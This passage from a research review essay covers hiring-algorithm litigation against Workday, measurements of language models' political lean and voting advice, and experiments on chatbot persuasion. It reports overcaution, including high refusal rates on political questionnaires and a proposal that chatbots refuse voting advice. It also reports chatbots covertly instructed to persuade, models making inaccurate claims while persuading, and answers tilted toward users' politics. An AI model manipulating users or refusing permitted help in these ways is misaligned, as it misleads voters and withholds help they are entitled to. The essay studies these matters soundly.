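Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the next ruling, on 22 June 2026, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Under that law, Workday could be liable for its own conduct without a separate finding against an employer, even when the applicant lives in another state. The judge also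 let a plaintiff argue that the software might infer illness from clues such as medical leave. The judge did not allow a claim of bias against Asian Americans, or an argument that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims.

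The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings in which Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that:

- there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of those people;
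- recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately;
- the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

The third argument would be strong if rejection rates for older applicants were the same with and without the tools, but the plaintiffs' accounts of their own rejections cannot establish those rates. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after they began using the tools. Without applicants' ages, neither side can show whether the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage.

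The pymetrics study supports the plaintiffs' view that a vendor's software can have adverse impact on a large scale. It also supports Workday's view that the effect can vary between jobs, since most of the positions studied showed no adverse impact on Black or Asian applicants. However, pymetrics trained separate models for its clients. If one of Workday's tools works the same way for every employer, its effects may be easier to examine together.

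The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract skills from an advertisement and an application, then rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. Workday says two different companies built these features, using different data. The court's order does not describe Candidate Skills Match as a large language model, so results for chat models may not apply to it. The complaint also alleges that Workday's screening tools incorporate pymetrics. Workday told the court that the connection only gives employers access to other companies' products.

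At a hearing on 9 March 2027, the court will consider whether the applicants can pursue their claims as a group. A ruling in their favor would not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### The rules on audits and proof

Adverse impact can start an investigation and help a plaintiff in court, but it does not by itself prove that an employer broke American law. A case can depend heavily on whether another method would have met the same business need with less disparity. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative.

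The federal government now disputes how far liability for disparate impact should extend, and Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (2025), put such liability under scrutiny. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's case but later deleted its guidance on AI and adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Even before the order, the commission had never brought its own case over AI at work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Private lawsuits can continue, and the 2026 rulings in Mobley's case came after the order.

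The dispute over disparate-impact liability resembles the one between identical treatment and comparable outcomes. Critics of the liability favour identical treatment, while supporters favour comparable outcomes. Supporters can also argue that software has no intentions to prove and that applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so unequal results may be the only evidence they can get.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with the law's enforcement. Employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so the absence of a published audit does not prove a violation.

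A more basic flaw in the city's guidance is that it lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of that data. Auditing pymetrics this way would have produced a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed every position where the ratio fell below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio separately for each position.

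Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, a newer Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which imposes duties on vendors and employers. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026, following the Act's original timetable, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the date may change. The Act relies partly on human oversight. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, however, having a human reviewer did little to correct a biased recommendation, which suggests that regulators should ask how often reviewers overrule such recommendations.

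## Political lean and voting advice

American employment law gives auditors a threshold for unequal selection rates, but there is no agreed equivalent for political slant. Most language models score left of centre on political questionnaires. On other tests, models have scored as centrist or nearly neutral, or have recommended a far-right party more often than voters' stated views justified. These findings can all be correct because the tests measure different things.

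### Questionnaires and concrete decisions

A typical questionnaire, such as the Political Compass, requires a model to agree or disagree with a list of statements, then places it on an economic and a social axis. Critics have attacked this method since ChatGPT's first year. TechSpot corrected a 2023 story about ChatGPT's left-wing bias after two Princeton computer scientists examined the study behind it. They found that the study had tested an outdated model with multiple-choice questions and weak prompts, and that GPT-4 refused to answer 84% of the time.

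Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models often gave different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option, and that results also changed with the wording, so they compared the Political Compass to a spinning arrow. A forced-choice test may measure a lean that users seldom encounter. Similarly, GPT-4o seemed to value lives by nationality until it could answer "no preference".

A more concrete question can change the result even when models can't answer freely. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models two Swiss tests. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire with items such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage. The other was a set of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, each with a summary from the official voters' booklet. On Smartvote, all 66 models clustered left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. Eight leading models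 agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but hesitate over specific changes. If a left-wing party recommends a yes on eight of ten proposals and a centrist party on four, a model that rejects all ten agrees with the left on two and with the centre on six, whatever its reasons. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. However, the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general aversion to change explains their shift less well. Some models may also have memorised the results, since GPT-5.4 chose the winning side 97.9% of the time.

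Models have shown the usual lean to the left on other concrete decisions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Most of the models were small and old, which may explain part of the difference from the Swiss result. The kind of proposal may also matter, because if left-wing parties support more of the motions, a model that tends to say yes will resemble them, just as a model that tends to say no resembles the Swiss centre. Comparing each model with a baseline that approves every motion would show how much of the agreement comes from this.

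Chen and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem, by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party said to have proposed it:

entity bias = % of motions approved with the party named − % approved with no party named

The score is the change in a model's approval rate, in percentage points, when a party's name is added to a motion, a test similar to swapping the name on a résumé. If a model approves 60% of motions without a party name and 45% when they are attributed to the far-right PVV, the score is −15. GPT-4o mini's approval fell markedly in all three countries when a motion carried the name of a right-wing party. A party's name can legitimately suggest what a vague motion is for, but the models did not penalise left-wing parties to the same extent.

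### Combining measures

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tried to reduce the dependence on any single test by combining four:

- how often a model's text uses phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "balanced budget";
- whether its policy recommendations for the United States are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning;
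- how positively it writes about 290 politicians, judges and journalists of the left and right;
- its results on three political questionnaires, each taken ten times.

GPT-4o mini classified the recommendations and the tone. The four results have different units, so Rozado converted each into a standard score and averaged them:

standard score = (model's result − average result) / standard deviation of the results

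All 20 assistants leaned left. Ranked from least to most lean, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b and xAI's Grok Beta came first, GPT-4o came 17th, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 came last. Base models leaned less, which suggests that post-training adds to the lean. However, base models often answer incoherently, which could hide a stronger lean.

The combined score can rank models but cannot show which ones are politically neutral, because a standard score of zero is only the average of the models tested. The evidence that models lean left comes from the separate measures, which also have weaknesses. The phrases Democrats favour may be more common in everyday English, as Rozado acknowledges, and a model used to classify other models' text may share their political slant. The phrase count did work on news outlets, where it correlated 0.80 with independent ratings of their politics.

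Researchers can also ask users to rate the political slant of a model's answers. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users, and more users trusted the answers. Raters bring their own politics, so ratings are most persuasive when people of different parties agree, because hostility to the left cannot explain why Democrats also rate an answer as left-leaning.

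### Which parties chatbots recommend

Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote wants to know which party fits their views, so the model's views should not affect the answer. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that before Britain's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to help them decide. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before the parliamentary election of October 2025.

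In February and March 2026, around the time of Denmark's general election, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes the results. The models took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which are questionnaires that help voters compare candidates. The researchers placed the answers on an economic policy axis and a libertarian-to-authoritarian axis. Every model was at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

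Brandl and colleagues then gave invented voters the answers of real candidates and asked the models to recommend a party to each voter. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. These last three parties are all on the right, but so is Liberal Alliance, so a simple preference for the left does not explain the pattern.

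The Dutch data protection authority found something similar before the 2025 election. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). The chatbots recommended the PVV 30% of the time and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA 25% of the time (Dutch News, *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). With 15 parties and equal numbers of profiles, perfect matching would have given those two parties about 13% combined. For one chatbot, their combined share exceeded 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views matched that party's.

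*Large Means Left* (2025) found that language models leaned left on the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German voting questionnaire, and that larger models leaned further left. Yet in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of a sample of 6,022 voters. About 15% of the sample had voted for the party.

| Country | Models' own answers or votes | Parties that the advice favoured |
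|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Centre or left of centre | Red–Green Alliance (left), Moderates (centre), Liberal Alliance (right) |
| Germany | Left of centre | AfD (far right) |
| Netherlands | Closest to left-wing parties | PVV (far right), GroenLinks-PvdA (left) |
| Norway | Closest to left-wing parties | Not tested |

The two columns mostly come from different models, so the table cannot show that any one model leans left on questionnaires but recommends right-wing parties to voters. It does show that a questionnaire result poorly predicts the advice voters receive.

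### Why moderate models give lopsided advice

A model that names only one party per voter can send most voters to one party even when another fits them almost as well. Suppose two right-wing parties have almost the same programme, and 100 voters fit the first while another 100 fit the second. If the model always judges the first party to be slightly closer, it recommends that party to all 200 voters, whatever the model's own political position. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch project, suggested that chatbots fail to distinguish similar parties and pick the one on the right side of the spectrum that seems a safe choice.

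A party's fame probably contributes, since models are trained on more text about large and controversial parties. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Dutch chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a young right-wing party with less press coverage.

The German experiment gives the best view of these errors because it had a benchmark. Atkinson and Saproza took voters' positions on taxes, immigration and climate policy from a national survey, on scales from 1 to 11, along with how important each issue was to them. Political scientists' ratings supplied the parties' positions. The benchmark then chose the party with the smallest total distance:

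distance = sum over the issues of (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

This benchmark recommended the AfD to 19–20% of the sample, so the voters' answers on those three issues account for about a third of the 14-point gap between Gemini's advice and the actual vote. The remaining nine or ten points are harder to justify. Gemini also recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2% of the sample, compared with 5% for the benchmark. Most of its errors were between parties on the same side of politics, such as recommending the AfD instead of the Christian Democrats, or the Social Democrats instead of Die Linke.

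One possible cause is that Gemini used a different rule. Suppose a voter is at 8 on immigration, where 11 is the most restrictive position, and two parties are at 7 and 11. A rule based on distance favors the first party. Some political scientists think voters instead prefer a party that takes their side strongly. A simple version of that rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of 6 by the party's. The first party then scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the second 2 × 5 = 10, so the more extreme party wins. Atkinson and Saproza could not tell whether Gemini applied such a rule, had more information about the AfD, or assigned the Christian Democrats different positions.

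Despite these errors, Gemini matched the benchmark for just under 70% of voters. For just over half, it recommended a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% a more distant one. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons, but refusing may most harm the people who know least about the parties. But three issues leave out most of what an election is about, and Gemini received numerical answers in batches of 20 voters, whereas real users describe their views loosely. In Hungary, where testers gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched the parties' positions, Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) concluded that neither offered reliable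 guidance.

Chatbots may also tilt their answers toward the user's politics. In the last days before the US midterms of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users asked their own accounts the same election questions with memory on and off. Preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) show that memory moved the answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift that came from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Apart from any political slant, chatbots were also getting voting facts wrong before the same election, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

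### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a fair test should look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

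On OpenAI's bias test, GPT-4o scored up to 0.107 and o3 up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. GPT-4o therefore looks fairly neutral on this test, although it was among the most slanted models in Rozado's ranking. The tests measured different things, since OpenAI penalised a model for pressing an opinion on the user and Rozado measured which political side its text resembled.

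OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If 1% of all responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of the political responses showed signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used paired requests, such as one essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and one in favour of a Republican alternative. A model counts as even-handed if it helps equally with both, with similar depth and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, and Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, at 46%.

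Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, and it ranked two competitors above itself, which is evidence against crude favouritism. In a smaller check, GPT-5 agreed with 92% of its verdicts on even-handedness, but two graders with the same slant could agree without either detecting the slant. The graders also sometimes interpreted the task differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

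A larger problem is that each company defined the standard, trained its models to meet it and then wrote the test. Anthropic has rewarded Claude in training for answers that reveal neither a conservative nor a liberal identity, so a high score partly shows that the training worked. In Anthropic's test, Claude had its usual hidden instructions, which include advice on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Both companies' tests focused on American politics, and Anthropic's covered only single replies. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with different settings, add topics from other countries and have people of opposing parties grade the answers.

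### The US order on "woke AI"

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The main legal instrument is Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", of 23 July 2025. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to give truthful answers, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models must not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

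In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Vendors can meet much of the requirement by providing documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and by giving users a way to report biased answers. The order covers government purchases, not what companies offer the public.

Supporters can argue that a government may set requirements for what it buys, and that officials who use a slanted model to draft letters or summarise evidence would spread its slant at public expense. Disclosure also lets buyers see a company's choices without requiring officials to approve individual answers.

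The main argument against the order is that it lets the party in power decide what counts as ideology. This order names a cause associated with the left, and a later president could name one associated with the right. The purchasing rule could also affect the public, because companies may prefer to adjust a model once for everyone. Enforcing neutrality also requires a way to measure it. GPT-4o could pass one of the tests above and fail another, so vendors would have an incentive to submit whichever result suited them. Governments could avoid some of these problems by requiring several independent tests and publishing all the results, without setting a pass mark.

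### What neutrality could mean

With paired requests, neutrality means equal space for each side. This works well for disagreements about values, such as how heavily to tax the rich, but badly when one side is wrong about a fact. Equally persuasive essays for and against a link between vaccines and autism, for example, would mislead readers. Anthropic partly allows for this in its guidelines by asking Claude to be accurate on every topic and to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

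Neutrality could also mean the centre of public opinion, which polls and elections can measure. But the centre differs between countries and moves over time. A model that followed it would have opposed interracial marriage in the United States in the 1950s, and today it would answer questions about abortion differently in Warsaw and Stockholm.

Fidelity to evidence avoids that problem but can make a model look partisan. If one party's supporters are wrong about a fact more often, an accurate model will contradict them more often. Most political arguments also involve questions that evidence can't settle. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not how many lost jobs are acceptable in return for better pay.

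Rozado recommends accuracy on facts and neutrality on all lawful opinions about values. This combination is easier to defend than any one of the three standards, though people also disagree about which facts are settled. It would require separate tests. Experts would check factual answers against the evidence, and paired requests would cover questions of value. Voting advice needs its own test, because an adviser that recommended every German party equally often would be wrong about most voters. A fair test would compare each recommendation with the party that best matches what the voter said.

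## Whether a slanted model changes people's political decisions

When researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for one political side, it clearly shifts people's opinions, and part of the shift can last for weeks. Models that merely lean to one side have had small or no detectable effects. There is still no good evidence that such a lean has changed an election result or a government's policy.

### Partisan chatbots and a city budget

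Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately slanted chatbots on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They randomly gave each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without mentioning that it might be biased. All three were GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions. The researchers told the liberal version to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", the conservative one as a "radical right US Republican", and the control as a neutral citizen. They also told the slanted versions what to support, and to avoid words such as "liberal" or "Republican" that would reveal the slant. On the Political Compass test, the control refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

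In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure policies before and after asking the chatbot about them. Conservatives usually support one of the policies (covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, or a unilateral foreign policy), and liberals usually support the other (multifamily housing, or the Lacey Act of 1900, which protects wildlife). The table compares each group's change of opinion with that of same-party participants who used the control chatbot. Positive numbers are shifts in a conservative direction, and parentheses mark results that could be due to chance.

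| Participants | Chatbot | Policy conservatives support | Policy liberals support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | (+0.01) |
| Democrats | Conservative | +0.98 | +1.44 |
| Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | (+0.20) |
| Republicans | Conservative | (+0.19) | +1.42 |

The numbers are coefficients from a logistic regression, not points on the seven-point opinion scale. A coefficient of 0.98 multiplies the odds of a more conservative shift by *e*^0.98, or about 2.7.

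Participants whose chatbot took the other party's side moved toward that side in three of the four cases. The exception was Republicans who discussed a liberal policy with the liberal chatbot. Even the control chatbot had moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on those policies, so the liberal chatbot had little room to move Republicans further.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among four services. They sent a draft budget to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. The table shows, in percentage points, how the budgets changed when the chatbot and participant were on opposite political sides.

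| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In both groups, about 8% of the budget moved to the services that the chatbot favoured. Some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot. Compared with the control group, the Democrats' changes were statistically clear only for education and veterans, and the Republicans' only for education and public safety. Participants may also have followed the chatbot's advice out of a wish to cooperate, since nearly half asked for its opinion and a bad budget would not hurt anyone.

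The two slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the control, and a fact-checker would find little to object to in either. But the conservative version emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized a fairer society.

### Whether awareness protects people

About 54% of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias reduced the chatbot's influence. People who said they knew more about AI than most were sometimes less affected, though the difference was clear only for Democrats discussing policies that conservatives support. Neither result is strong, because the groups were small and people who say they know about AI differ in other ways, such as the Republicans among them being more often men and having more education.

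*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Some participants, chosen at random, got a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's beliefs by 48%.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's mistaken beliefs. Warnings about bias that protect people from a manipulative chatbot could therefore also make them ignore accurate information.

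### Models told to persuade

Fisher and colleagues tested one old model on American partisans, who sent it about five messages each, and measured the effect right afterwards. Two much larger projects, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, used newer models, included other countries and contacted participants again a month later.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

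The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, while information about the individual user added less than a point. However, this instruction also made them less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to be what changed people's minds, since telling a Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

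Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. For the *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts.

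Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. This is only loosely comparable to a change in support for a candidate, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for Harris will probably still vote for Trump. Nature Asia points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters outside an experiment could end the conversation.

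Persuasive conversations can also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions and found sizeable effects. However, signing a petition takes a few seconds and may be much easier to influence than voting.

### Why a lean has a different effect

Fisher and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take a side, so their results belong with the persuasion experiments and cannot show how the ordinary left-of-centre lean of most models affects users. A model instructed to persuade picks evidence for one conclusion, answers the user's objections and keeps returning to the point. A model that only leans may explain one side more fully or describe it in warmer words, but the user decides what to discuss and the answer may include good arguments for the other side.

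In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured many models' positions on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, then picked the most liberal and most conservative models on each issue. In an experiment, 1,523 Americans supported or opposed a proposal, either after a three-minute conversation with a model or with no conversation beforehand. The experiment compared models told to argue their side with models told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

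Without the instruction to argue, the models' lean had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). With it, the effect was 10.6 points larger. This may be because conversations with instructed models ended on the model's side 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. A lean that was clear in a questionnaire therefore had little influence on where an ordinary conversation ended.

Aldahoul and colleagues decided in advance on the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, and the experiment ruled out an effect that large. A smaller effect could still exist, and might add up over many conversations. The issues were also familiar ones on which many people already had firm views.

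A lean may have more influence where people know less. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one, all factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Their average answers, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), were:

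| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The liberal summaries affected liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

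The evidence for the default effect is weaker than the overall average suggests. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Wikipedia is also not a perfectly neutral baseline, so the result shows that the two sources influence readers differently but doesn't measure how far either is from neutral. Karell told PsyPost that well-known events would probably have shown no effect, and that nobody has yet tested whether small effects accumulate (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*).

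An earlier test, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), reported that models moved American voters toward Joe Biden without being told to persuade them. Biden supporters and neutral voters shifted further when the model's replies were more favourable to him. But a model's replies depend partly on what the user writes, so people already warming to Biden may have prompted more favourable replies. Aldahoul and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the models at random.

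Researchers also disagree on whether people resist a chatbot that takes the other party's side. Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts among people who initially opposed the candidate. Aldahoul and colleagues found smaller shifts when a model argued against the participant's party, a result they had not predicted and want others to replicate. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), users sometimes moved away from a chatbot's position when its arguments appealed to values they did not share.

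### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in almost all these experiments had to discuss or read about a political subject, which people seldom do with a chatbot by choice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly gave some participants a version with a hidden instruction to argue, whenever the conversation allowed, against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

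Eight weeks of using a model with a hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would have changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But this is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. Timing may also have mattered, since the researchers measured the open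 conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old.

Participants with the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose users. A general political lean could affect every political conversation instead of one subject, but such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and just under 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

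### Use by public officials

There is very little evidence on how slanted models affect officials. None of these experiments tested them, and a participant who plays a mayor for a few minutes has no staff, council or voters to answer to. Fisher and colleagues mention parliaments that use AI and a study of how far Europeans see AI-assisted budget decisions as legitimate, but both sources date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Recruiters readily follow biased recommendations, so a similar effect on officials is plausible, but it would need to be tested on officials directly.

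Researchers could start by giving budget officers from many cities the same case file, with a summary by a liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or balanced model, and comparing their recommendations. A government department introducing an AI assistant could go further and randomly assign models with different leans to its offices. Comparing offices with and without an assistant would measure the effect of using AI, not the effect of its slant.

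### What would show an effect on votes

For votes, researchers could randomly give consenting users either a company's usual model or a more balanced version for several months before an election, then ask how they voted. The experiment would have to be very large. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share voting for a party and *d* is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in an evenly split electorate. Knowing how participants had voted before would reduce that number.

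The effect on an election also depends on how many voters ask a chatbot for help. In Britain's local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters did. If a chatbot's slant changed the votes of 2% of those people, all towards one party, that party's share would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race.

Researchers have estimated television's effect on voting by comparing towns that received a channel at different times. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. A new chatbot usually reaches the whole country at once, so researchers can't make the same comparison. A company could create a similar comparison by releasing a new model to a random share of its users before an election, but outsiders could use it only if the company shared the data.
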